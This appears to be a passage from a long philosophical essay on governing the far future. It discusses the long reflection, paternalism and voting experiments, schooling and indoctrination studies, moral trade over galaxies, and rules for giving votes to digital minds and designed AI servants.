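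Stopping growth could also make the reflection worse. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress might damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. People learn about values partly by living in new conditions. If Europeans had halted technology in 1700 to debate the proper role of women, they would have had no reliable contraception and little idea how many women would choose a career given the chance.

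Goldstein and Salib also suggest that liberal societies may already be in a long reflection, since their citizens have spent centuries debating what is valuable and revising their conclusions. They ask what the proposal would add if that is so. The best answer is probably a firmer guarantee that nobody ends the debate. That is a much smaller reform than pausing history, and is more like an amendable constitution than a world authority.

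### When the machine reaches a surprising verdict

A short reflection would avoid much of this trouble. Soares says that a short one is better if it is enough, and AI systems might do millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what happens if an AI system reaches a conclusion that almost everyone finds absurd. Forcing people to obey it would be illiberal. If the system instead published its case and tried to persuade them, they might ignore it.

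People might well ignore a machine's advice about what is valuable, even if it was right. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an argument that would convince you after millions of years of thought may not convince you today, and they compare the task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. But part of what makes something an offer is that people can turn it down. A machine with a good record on questions people can check, such as those in medicine or engineering, might slowly earn some trust on other questions, though people would have no equally clear way to check its answers about what is ultimately valuable. If the machine could persuade anyone of anything, people's agreement would no longer show that they had used their own judgment.

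### What a value threshold recommends

Goldstein and Salib's last objection concerns the 50% mark in the definition of viatopia. They imagine a society with two options. In one, a small group with good morals tries to seize power and end democracy. The attempt has a 20% chance of leading to a society worth 50% of the best that is physically possible. In the other, the society keeps its markets and democracy and is certain to reach 45%.

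If a failed seizure is worth nothing, the first option has an expected value of 10% (20% of 50%). The second is worth 45%, more than four times as much. But only the seizure could reach the 50% mark, so someone who cared only about reaching it would choose the seizure.

This is a good warning against treating the mark as a target, but it is less clear that MacAskill's definition supports the seizure. He defines viatopia by expected value, so a society that has just begun a gamble worth 10% is further from viatopia than a democracy worth 45%. He also measures against the best feasible outcome, while Goldstein and Salib measure against the physical maximum, which may be higher. If the best feasible outcome is worth 80% of the physical maximum, the democracy is worth about 56% of the best feasible outcome (45/80) and is already a viatopia.

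MacAskill counts an outcome as the whole history of a society, so a person who thinks that a dictator's seizure of power spoils whatever follows can refuse to call the result near-best. Goldstein and Salib's test has no such clause. It favours whichever institutions would produce the most value on average. In their example, it favours democracy because the seizure will probably fail. If the seizure had a 95% chance of success, its expected value would be 47.5%, and the test would favour it over democracy, unless people have a claim to govern themselves that does not depend on the odds.

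## From 2010: experiments on restricting, advising and schooling others

Experiments can show how people behave when they decide for others, and whether a rule works better when the people under it chose it. Governments have also run rough experiments by changing what schools teach in some places and years but not in others. The results matter because much of the argument rests on guesses about behaviour, such as the guess that 90% of settlers would approve of whichever land system they grew up with. But no experiment can settle the moral question of whether people have a claim to govern themselves, whatever the odds, because being willing to overrule a stranger doesn't give anyone the right to do so.

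### Removing a stranger's options

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, gave 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne some control over a stranger's pay. One menu offered the stranger nothing today and €15 in six months, €3 today and €10 later, or €5 today and €1 later. The decider chose which of these options the stranger could have, and had to leave at least one. She gained nothing either way. She could also write the stranger a message, or mark an option with a red asterisk to advise against it, so she could give her opinion without removing an option.

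Deciders still removed the least patient option 33% of the time, compared with 12% for the middle option and 5% for the most patient one. Only 38% never removed anything. After restricting a menu, they said 65% of the time that the smaller menu was better for the stranger, and one explained that he wanted to protect the stranger from himself. They don't seem to have been worried about temptation, because they were at least as strict when even the earliest payment was a week away. They gave some weight to what the stranger wanted. They were stricter with someone who called himself impatient and regretted it than with someone who was happy to be impatient, but the difference averaged only 31 cents.

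The experiment also tested where these judgments came from. Impatient people should be the strictest if deciders assume that strangers share their weaknesses, while patient people should be the strictest if deciders assume that their own ideals are right for everyone. The deciders' patience had been measured a few days earlier, when they made similar choices for themselves, and the results clearly fit the second explanation. Among those who ever restricted, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did. People who never restricted anyone showed the same bias when the experimenters made them pick a single option for the stranger. They had much the same views about what was good for him, but would not impose them unless they had to.

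Deciders also misjudged what strangers wanted because they expected others to choose much as they would. A patient decider could therefore set a strict limit and think it would affect hardly anyone. Among the most patient quarter of those who restricted, 29.5% underestimated how many people their limit would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. The settlement's founders could easily make the same mistake. If they love common land, they will probably overestimate how many settlers would choose it freely, and so see little harm in taking away the alternative.

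### Informing and overruling

In Cologne the deciders knew little about the strangers. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, removed that uncertainty. They matched 8,004 Americans with online workers who were about to choose between a certain $4 and a gamble with an even chance of $10 or nothing. Each worker was wrong about the odds and wanted the gamble, but would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds. The researchers told the participants all this, then let half of them give the worker the $4 without asking him and the other half tell him the true odds.

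Participants were far more willing to inform the worker (87%) than to overrule him (32%), even though either would get him what he really preferred. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated the odds or someone had given him the wrong figures. Republicans behaved much like everyone else, which may mean that political quarrels over paternalism are mostly about whether it works.

Overruling someone is easy to justify in this case, and Mill's rule would probably allow it, just as it lets an official pull a man back from a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. Some participants may have refused because they valued the worker's freedom, but others may have thought the gamble was better, since it pays $5 on average.

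A second study, with 6,033 other Americans, separated these reasons. It repeated the two choices, with similar results (35% overruled the worker and 82.5% informed him), and had a third group choose for him. In that group, 70% picked the $4. So about 35% thought the $4 was better for him and would impose it, while about 34% thought it was better but would not impose it. The 17.5% who would not inform him presumably thought he was better off with the gamble. That leaves about 13% who would tell him the odds even though they would have picked the gamble for him.

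A government should therefore be careful not to mistake wide support for information campaigns for opposition to force. Some supporters object to force on principle, while others would happily use it. The 30% who picked the gamble for the worker are more worrying, because they knew he would not want it if he understood the odds.

### Whether a rule works better when people vote for it

People often obey rules better when they helped make them. Farmers, for instance, break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves. But farmers who can agree on rules may be more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way to separate the effect of making the rules from this difference in cooperativeness.

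In the experiment, 276 students at Brown University were put into groups of four. In each round, a student was paired with another member of her group, and each chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they got 50 points each, and if neither did, they got 40 each. If only one cooperated, she got 10 and the other got 60. A student therefore earned more points by not cooperating, whatever her partner did. After ten rounds, the groups voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, a student would earn more on average by cooperating only if the chance that her partner cooperated was above about 94%.

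The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students knew whether the vote or the computer had decided. Here is how many students in groups with the fine cooperated in the next round.

| | The vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for the fine | 82% (of 55) | 58% (of 33) |
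| Students who voted against it | 41% (of 17) | 42% (of 31) |
| All students | 72% (of 72) | 50% (of 64) |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting, because groups that voted for the fine contained more people who wanted it. The first row avoids this by comparing people who voted the same way and differed only in whether their group's votes counted, which was decided by chance.

Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of these points to differences between the groups' members, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

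The second row matters more for legitimacy, because a decider most needs the right to rule when people disagree. Students who had voted against the fine cooperated no more after losing a vote than after a computer had overruled everyone. They did cooperate more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting partners who supported the fine. That looks more like adjusting to other people's behaviour than respecting the vote.

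Later work makes the benefit of voting look less dependable. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, confirmed the benefit in the 2010 data with a new method but found none in a new experiment, where people did a task for pay and their earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore help mainly when people need a reason to expect cooperation from one another. Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri (2024), in *A simple twist of fate*, found that people contributed about as much to a common fund with democratic institutions as without them, although politicians kept less for themselves under elections or referendums. A review of such experiments, *Is there a dividend of democracy?* (2024), concludes that many studies find a benefit but that it is not guaranteed. Accepting a rule by vote seems to make people see it as more legitimate in some cultures but not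 in others.

*The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* reports an experiment in which people cooperated more under a rule their group's leader had chosen than under the same rule imposed from outside, but only if they had elected the leader. The effect was especially clear among people who had not wanted the rule. It is unclear why they responded when the losing voters at Brown did not. They may have found it easier to accept a decision by someone their group had elected than to accept losing a vote on the rule itself.

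In the Brown experiment, a computer imposed the decisions. People might react much more strongly to a human ruler who ignored their votes, because they could accuse a human, unlike a computer, of arrogance or of favouring friends.

### What the next group inherits

Most settlers would be born long after the founders voted on a charter. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, tested whether the benefit of a vote extends to people who took no part in it. A first group either voted on whether to have a system of penalties or had this decided at random, and a second group then inherited the result. The second group knew how the decision was made but not how well the first group had cooperated.

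The vote helped the first group cooperate, as it had at Brown. But Langenbach and Tausch found that the second group cooperated no better under penalties its predecessors had chosen than under penalties imposed by chance. When the first group had voted against penalties, the second group cooperated slightly less. This counts somewhat against Madison's hope that a constitution gains authority as it ages, though laboratory groups have no national holidays or schoolbooks to teach them reverence for their predecessors.

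Practising self-government for a long time might have more effect than hearing about one old vote. Rustagi (2024), in *Historical Self-Governance and Norms of Cooperation*, compared Swiss municipalities that began to govern themselves in the Middle Ages, because a noble family died out without an heir, with others that stayed under feudal lords for another 600 years. People from the municipalities that governed themselves earlier have stronger norms of cooperation today. The comparison is better than most because the family's extinction was close to an accident, but the two groups may have come to differ in other ways over six centuries. People in the earlier group also kept governing themselves, unlike the settlers who inherit a fixed charter.

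In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied how people decide what to leave for those who come after them. In the basic game, as the Harvard Gazette (2014) describes it, five online players draw from a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If together they take no more than half, the pool refills for the next five players, but if they take more, every later group gets nothing. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

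Players nearly always exhausted the pool when they decided individually, but consistently preserved it when they voted and everyone took the median amount. Suppose three players want to take 10 units each and two want 20 each. Acting individually, they take 70 in total and the pool is gone. If they vote, each takes the median of 10, so they take 50 in total and the pool refills. *Caring for the future* (Bownds, 2014), drawing on the study's abstract, reports that voting lets a cooperative majority restrain the rest and reassures people who will hold back only if others do. Voting worked only if the result bound everyone. In the example, if the two players who wanted 20 could ignore the result, the pool would be lost again.

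This is good evidence that some harm to later people comes from a minority whom the majority would like to stop, but it doesn't show that voting makes people care more about the future. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics leaves open whether the study's vote created a sense of responsibility or only gave more power to people who already had one. If three of the five had wanted 20 units each, the vote would have forced the other two to help exhaust the pool.

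The game also leaves out the hardest part of the founders' problem, which is guessing the next group's values. Voters who care about that group would have to do this in a vote on land law, but in the game everyone knows that its members want more units.

### Schoolbooks in China

Schools can influence people for years, whereas laboratory games last only an hour or two. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new textbooks that the government explicitly intended to shape young people's political views. Provinces adopted them in different years, and *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this variation to measure their effect.

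Researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Students of the same age might have used old or new textbooks, depending on their province. Because the provinces might also differ in other ways, the researchers compared older students from the same provinces, who had all used the old textbooks. For example, new-textbook students from one province might score 5 points higher on trust in officials than old-textbook students from another. If older students from the first province also scored 2 points higher than those from the second, the new textbooks would account for the other 3 points.

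Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, had a more positive view of how China is governed, were more sceptical of free markets and thought differently about democracy and political participation there. These changes mostly matched the government's stated aims. The evidence on what students did, rather than said, was mixed. The government had also changed the university entrance exam, so ambitious students had good reason to learn the new answers, and some may have been repeating them in the survey.

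Even with that doubt, the study suggests that a government can create some of the endorsement it later receives. The students were among the most academically successful in the country, so the effect was not limited to people who found the material hard to question.

### Children of the Nazi years

It would matter less if people dropped such views after hearing the other side. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, studied people who had had more than half a century to drop them. They used German surveys from 1996 and 2006 that included questions about Jews, such as whether Jews exploit their victim status for money. Someone born in 1930 was 15 when the regime fell and 66 in the year of the first survey.

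Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. Old age or old-fashioned manners don't explain the difference, because the oldest people were less prejudiced. Average views were worse as well, so a few extremists did not produce the result. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably had more effect than radio or cinema. That is plausible, but the same children also joined the Hitler Youth and lived through the war, and comparing birth years can't fully separate the effects of these experiences from those of lessons.

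Indoctrination worked best in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that a district's past votes for such parties predicted attitudes there generations later, partly because parents passed on their prejudices. Where parents already agreed with the teacher, children heard the same views at home and at school.

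These Germans spent long adult lives in a society that openly rejected what school had taught them, which is what the founders' opponents would want for the settlers. Many must have changed their minds, since the survey found a difference between generations, not a whole generation of believers. But freedom to reconsider did not undo the effect. So Locke's claim that force cannot produce belief seems wrong about children, and letting settlers revise the charter at thirty would only partly make up for a one-sided education at ten.

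### The ban on German in American schools

After the First World War, several American states barred the German language from their schools, hoping to make immigrants' children more American. Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, found that the policy had the opposite effect on the children it reached. They were less likely to volunteer to serve in the Second World War and more likely to marry other people of German descent and give their own children distinctly German names.

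In slides from 2023, she argues that this happened because parents who opposed the policy put more effort into passing on their culture at home, and friends and neighbours reinforced it. She looks for evidence that parents made up for what the schools had dropped in records of Lutheran church life, including the number of Sunday school pupils and the share of services held in German.

School language laws did not generally cause this kind of backlash. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, discusses Fouka's work alongside a study of English-only laws that found very little effect on average. Immigrants' children in states with these laws were about as likely as those elsewhere to become fluent in English, stay in school or serve in the war. Most were learning English quickly anyway. The laws did improve English literacy among children in city centres and those whose parents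 could not read or speak English.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A law can make some children feel more German without changing their English, because speaking a language is different from feeling loyal to a country. A government that measured only fluency would not have detected this harm.

### When the teaching took hold

Parents' attitudes seem to explain much of the difference. Nazi schooling worked best where families already shared the prejudice, while the American ban faced opposition from families who could keep their language alive in their churches. The settlement's founders should therefore expect more success with children whose parents already like common land, and more trouble from a close community of growers with its own Sunday school.

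The method probably matters too. When a state bans a family's language, the family notices at once that the state objects to who they are. New paragraphs in a politics textbook are easier to miss, and a student who wants a university place has a reason to learn them. If that is right, an imposition meets less resistance the more it looks like ordinary teaching, so a lack of protest is weak evidence that nobody has imposed anything.

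But neither explanation holds in every case. Fouka lists nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as places where school language policies made people more alike. The studies also measured different things, from survey answers to marriages, so their results don't show which methods are stronger. Three cases that differ in so many ways can suggest explanations, but they are too few to test them.

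### Untested questions

In the Cologne and US experiments, people made decisions for adult strangers, with only a few euros or dollars at stake. Bartling and colleagues ask whether people behave differently as parents or in other cultures. The answer could change the conclusions considerably, since most people who shape someone else's values are shaping those of their own children.

We also learn little from the paternalism experiments about how it feels to have one's choices restricted. In Cologne the strangers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so nobody could observe whether they resented losing one or came to be glad of it. Their disagreement with the deciders was also about patience, and people who would tell someone to wait six months for €15 may well refuse to tell him that his religion is false, which is much harder.

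None of the school studies compares imposing a value with offering it. Researchers could do this by teaching two groups of children the case for common land, giving one group the best objections and hiding them from the other, and then returning thirty years later to see which group still believed it and could explain why. This would show whether values last as well when people have been free to reject them, but hiding the objections would be hard to justify to the second group's parents.

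Different-people choices, which change who is born, are even harder to study by experiment. The later players in the resource game existed no matter how much the earlier ones took, and could have said afterwards that they wanted more units. After a different-people choice, researchers can ask only the people who were born what they would have preferred.

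## From 2015: dividing the future among people who disagree

Settlers may go on disagreeing about common land whatever the experiments show, but they can still make deals. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes deals that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. Neither side has to win the argument, because each gives up something it cares about less in return for something it cares about more.

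### Trading across a disagreement

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the poor for as long as he eats no meat, and either can end the deal at any time. Suppose Victoria values Paul's vegetarianism at 10 points and counts her donation as a net loss of 3, while Paul values the donation at 8 and counts giving up meat as a loss of 2. She gains 7 by her own standards and he gains 6 by his, so they can tell that the deal benefits both of them without comparing her points with his.

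People can trade even when they want opposite things. Ord imagines that Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own side. They should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

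A moral trade is an offer between the people who make it, since either can refuse. But it needs an unusual kind of trust, because Victoria can ask Paul what he has eaten, but neither of them can be sure what he would have eaten without the deal. Ord also warns that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

Outsiders may dislike the result too. Ord mentions legislators who trade votes on different bills. Suppose one wants to ban alcohol, another wants to ban gambling, and neither ban would pass alone. By swapping votes they may pass both, though the people who drink or bet had no part in the deal. Ord thinks moral trade is very unlikely to do more harm than good if people of all views take part, but this doesn't protect people who can't take part.

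### One galaxy for the majority

In their 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the whole future. They suppose that most people have ordinary moral views and would be satisfied with a flourishing Milky Way, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total happiness, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take all the other reachable galaxies.

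To see why both might agree, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies within reach. The majority gives the Milky Way 90 points out of 100 and the others 10 in total. The minority gives each galaxy a tenth of a point.

| | Each side gets half of everything | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50 (45 for half the Milky Way, 5 for half the rest) | 90 |
| Minority | 50 | 99.9 |

The trade works because, on the majority's view, more galaxies add little value once it has the Milky Way. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests a similar split between humans and digital minds, meaning conscious software, which might one day get far more happiness than humans can from the same resources. If digital minds got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider the outcome about 99.99% as good as the best possible one. By ordinary human standards,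 it might still be more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because there would be so much wealth to share.

The gains disappear if both groups want as many galaxies as they can get and don't care which ones. Each group starts with 500 galaxies, worth 50 points, and moving 100 galaxies from one to the other only changes the scores to 60 and 40.

They could do better by making something that satisfies both views. If one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they might fill every galaxy with minds that are both blissful and wise. If these minds were 80% as blissful and 80% as wise as possible, each group would score 80 instead of 50. Similar views can be harder to combine than very different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two groups who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

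Goldstein and Salib object that this treats resources as fixed. More of the universe moves out of reach every year, so if one group develops faster ships while the other works on better computers, each may end up with more than it would have had alone. They are right, and this gives rivals a good reason to cooperate. But if the groups share the gains equally, each still gets only about half of what they could achieve together, so neither comes close to its ideal future.

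### Threats

A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met, but a threat works by making one side worse off. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, the resources go to projects he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. The man who starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop is doing much the same on a small scale.

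Even rare threats could do enormous damage. Suppose people carry out threats by filling 10 of the 1,000 galaxies with misery, and fill the other 990 with happiness. If a galaxy of misery counts 100 times as much as a galaxy of happiness, the total is 990 minus 1,000, or −10, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether trade would lead to a nearly ideal future on each of several moral views, with and without threats.

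| If, on the correct view... | Nobody carries out threats | People spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying them out |
|---|---|---|
| value levels off, and bad things don't count much more than good ones | Likely | Likely |
| value levels off, but bad things count much more | Likely | Unlikely |
| value levels off, with separate totals for good and bad | Likely | Unlikely |
| value keeps rising in proportion to resources, and bad things don't count much more | Doubtful, unless the view combines unusually well with others | Equally doubtful |
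| value keeps rising in proportion, and bad things count much more | Doubtful, for the same reason | Unlikely |

The third row is the least obvious. Suppose happiness stops adding value once it fills one galaxy, and misery stops subtracting value at the same point. A single galaxy of misery would then cancel the happiness in all the others.

Preventing threats would clearly be very valuable. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, and they say they haven't studied the subject closely. A threat can also benefit the person who makes it even if nobody carries it out. If people with good values are less willing to make threats, they may steadily lose resources to people who do make them.

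### Keeping markets and elections instead

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would help groups divide the galaxies even if they don't trust each other. But if such a contract also bound the groups' descendants, it would work like the settlement's water system. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in a liberal society would want such strong, lasting deals. In their 2026 paper, they propose keeping markets, elections and individual rights, with reforms, even if people and AIs spread across space. In a conversation with Moorhouse, they said their "null hypothesis" was that today's liberal institutions may already hold most of the answers.

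Their case for markets is partly that prices reveal knowledge people can't put into words. A settler may be unable to explain why one field suits her better than another, but her bid shows how much she wants it. Markets also reward inventors and let people trade without agreeing on what the goods are for.

Elections can give rulers a reason to spend money on things everyone can use. A ruler who has 1,000 coins and depends on five generals can give them 200 coins each. One who needs 500 voters could give them only two coins each, and would probably do better to build a harbour. Elections can also make promises more believable. If the rich promise to share their wealth when the poor are close to revolt, they may change their minds once the danger has passed, but if they have given the poor the vote, they can't easily take it back. Voters can also remove a government when things are going badly,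 even if they don't know which policy is best.

Goldstein and Salib think these arguments mostly still hold in the far future and some get stronger. For example, correcting mistakes matters more when a ruler might live for thousands of years. They admit that elections may add less knowledge once individuals can make very accurate predictions.

This kind of compromise can continue while people disagree about goals. The settlement's shepherds and growers can trade wool for fruit, vote on grazing rules and protect each other's right to speak without deciding whether land should belong to everyone. If the rules turn out badly, they can vote again. A permanent division of the galaxies wouldn't allow that, which matters because the people who sign such a deal may misjudge what they or their children will want.

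One objection is that markets distribute goods according to money rather than need. If a rich man will pay $1 million for a statue of himself and 1,000 poor people can pay only $5 each towards a clinic, the builders will make the statue. Goldstein and Salib reply that a government can tax the rich and give money to the poor, who can then bid for what they need. This is a good reply where the poor can vote, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks people's preferences are bad, because markets would still serve those preferences. Goldstein and Salib accept that permanently fixed values would be more worrying if welfare consists of things like friendship or pleasure, regardless of what people want.

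They are also relaxed about people claiming resources in space on a first-come basis, because later trade can move the resources to whoever values them most. Rockefeller's Standard Oil dominated the oil industry, but it doesn't dominate the world economy now. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because American courts broke up Standard Oil, and a government may find it much harder to break up a company that controls a distant galaxy.

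### People who are not at the table

Elections count only the people who are present, and future people can't take part in markets either, as Schmidt and Barrett note. They also have no power in a bargain over galaxies, because they own nothing that anyone wants and can't refuse to cooperate. Shulman and Bostrom warn that dividing resources by bargaining power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Under such a division, future people would get only what the bargainers chose to give them.

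Other people's goodwill may do quite a lot to protect those who can't bargain. The animals and the poor in Ord's example do well because Victoria and Paul care about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a minority who care about digital minds could similarly pay everyone else to treat those minds better. Suppose kind treatment is worth 10 to the minority and would cost the majority 2. A payment of 5 leaves both sides better off. If kind treatment would cost the majority 12, there is no deal, and the minds suffer. So goodwill protects those who can't bargain most effectively when nobody gains much by exploiting them.

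The division of the galaxies is a trade between the parties, but the people born in the total utilitarians' 999 galaxies have to live in a society that one of those parties designed. That society is imposed on them, however pleasant their lives are.

Goldstein and Salib hope that longer lives will help. Someone who expects to live a thousand years has a selfish reason to look after the far future, and her inventions may benefit people born later. But they concede that she will often prefer investments whose benefits she can keep for herself. She will also still be voting centuries from now, which could make it harder for young people to outvote the old.

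A government could protect future people more directly. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt argues that people who give great weight to the far future should be liberals, and that protecting later people's freedom can justify some limits on present freedom, for example to slow climate change. Gregory and Maheshwari object to going further by creating expert panels with vetoes, or laws that only a 90% majority could repeal. They think such institutions are undemocratic, even when those who run them claim to speak for trillions of people not yet born.

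Another possibility is to guarantee everyone a minimum, regardless of what they can offer in return. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For the roughly eight billion people now alive, that adds up to less than a thousandth of 1%, which would leave almost everything for other uses. They think past generations should probably get something too, such as having their wishes carried out. But shares of this size can't cover more than a quadrillion people, and someone has to decide how many people there will be.

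### Making new voters

Suppose 100 adults will vote on the settlement's land law. Sixty want common land and 40 want private estates. Before the vote, the 40 create 40 new adults who sincerely prefer estates. Everyone gets an equal vote, and estates win by 80 to 60. Nobody has lied to the voters or threatened them.

The supporters of common land can respond by creating 21 voters of their own and winning 81 to 80. Their opponents can then create more, and the two sides can continue until one can't afford any more voters. The result then depends on which side can produce more voters. Goldstein and Salib expect the same with AI voters, with the most votes going to whoever could buy the most computing power.

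Bargaining has the same problem. If the settlement divides 1,000 plots equally among its 100 adults, the original 40 get 400. After they create 40 allies, their side gets about 571 and the majority's share falls from 600 to about 429.

People have tried to win elections by adding voters who agree with them. In 1855, thousands of Missourians crossed into Kansas to help elect a legislature that supported slavery. Raising children to vote the same way is slow and unreliable, because they take about eighteen years to reach voting age and may disagree with their parents. If digital minds could vote, someone who copied one with its opinions intact could add like-minded voters in minutes.

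Any method that bases a decision on what people want must start with a list of people. Whoever controls who comes to exist can change that list, and so control later votes, bargains and tests of what everyone would accept. If the settlement's founders could create settlers, they could outnumber the 10% who reject the land system they grew up with instead of persuading them.

### Rules for copies and designed minds

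Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who may create such minds. In their earlier paper, they suggest people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Governments could also limit creation with permits, or require creators to put up enough money to support the new minds. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AIs' combined share of the vote, giving no vote to AIs designed to obey particular people, or requiring some random variation in new AIs' opinions. The table applies these rules to the 40 new voters.

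| Rule | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy shares its maker's vote | Common land wins, 60 to 40 | The copies are full adults with half a vote each |
| New minds have at most 10% of all votes | Common land wins, 60 to about 51 | New minds stay a minority however many there are |
| New minds' views vary at random, with half on each side | Common land wins, 80 to 60 | Someone decides which views go into the draw |
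| Minds designed to obey have no vote | Common land wins, 60 to 40, if all 40 are obedient | It may be hard to tell obedience from agreement |
| Creators need permits | Depends on who gets them | Whoever issues the permits can shape the electorate |

Treating new minds differently may look like prejudice, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would probably limit how many they made. The comparison supports some limits on reproduction, but it doesn't support giving the resulting children less of a vote for life. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic. Counting votes does get harder if nobody can say whether a thousand identical copies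 are a thousand people or one.

Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules should be in a constitution, beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. That seems necessary, because the first group to pack the electorate could otherwise repeal them. But it means that even in a liberal society, the people there at the start have to decide how others may join, and those who join later can't have agreed to those rules. Goldstein and Salib also mention installing basic liberal values in new AIs, which would be a much more direct way of choosing what later voters think.

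### Minds made to be content

Shulman and Bostrom worry that digital minds could outnumber humans and take back the share that a compromise had given humans. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the compromise. They ask whether it is wrong to design someone's preferences so that she will consent. They point out that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that there may be no natural default. But the programmers, like the settlement's founders, still have to justify what they choose, and they would be choosing preferences that protect their own side's property.

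In the later work, Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent isn't enough to protect AIs if someone has engineered that consent. They also warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. They think creators should design minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but should try not to create a mind that will be miserable, even if it would approve. The second rule is essential because a skilled designer could otherwise satisfy the first by making a mind that approves of anything.

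The hardest case is a servant who enjoys serving. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, imagines AIs that matter morally, are about as intelligent as humans and want only to serve. They never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating such servants, but Bales argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, or ability to govern themselves.

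Part of his argument is that all the servants' aims depend on someone else's. Such an AI wants to vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She probably has some wishes of her own, but the AI has none. The rest of his argument is that the servants' makers gave them desires they can't shed, and did so in order to use them.

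Petersen points out that people have bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and few of us think that wrong. Bales replies that labradors want many other things, and often want to fetch when nobody wants them to. Defenders of creating willing servants can also appeal to the non-identity problem, since the servant would otherwise not exist. Bales answers that a man who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table may wrong her even if she enjoys the meal. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because she had already made a choice for him to override. Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery is closer to the servant's case. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's life was worth living. Still, Kavka's slave is not free to leave, and a defender may think this difference is morally decisive.

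Bales admits that he may be relying too much on human examples. As with Carlsmith's Bob, much depends on whether the servant can reconsider. Freedom to leave means little to someone whose makers ensured she would never want to, but it means more to an AI that likes helping people and also has other interests.

Willing servants would also raise a problem about voting. If they could vote, their owners would in effect have extra votes. Under Goldstein and Salib's rule they couldn't vote, so the law would govern intelligent beings who had no say in it and would never ask for one.
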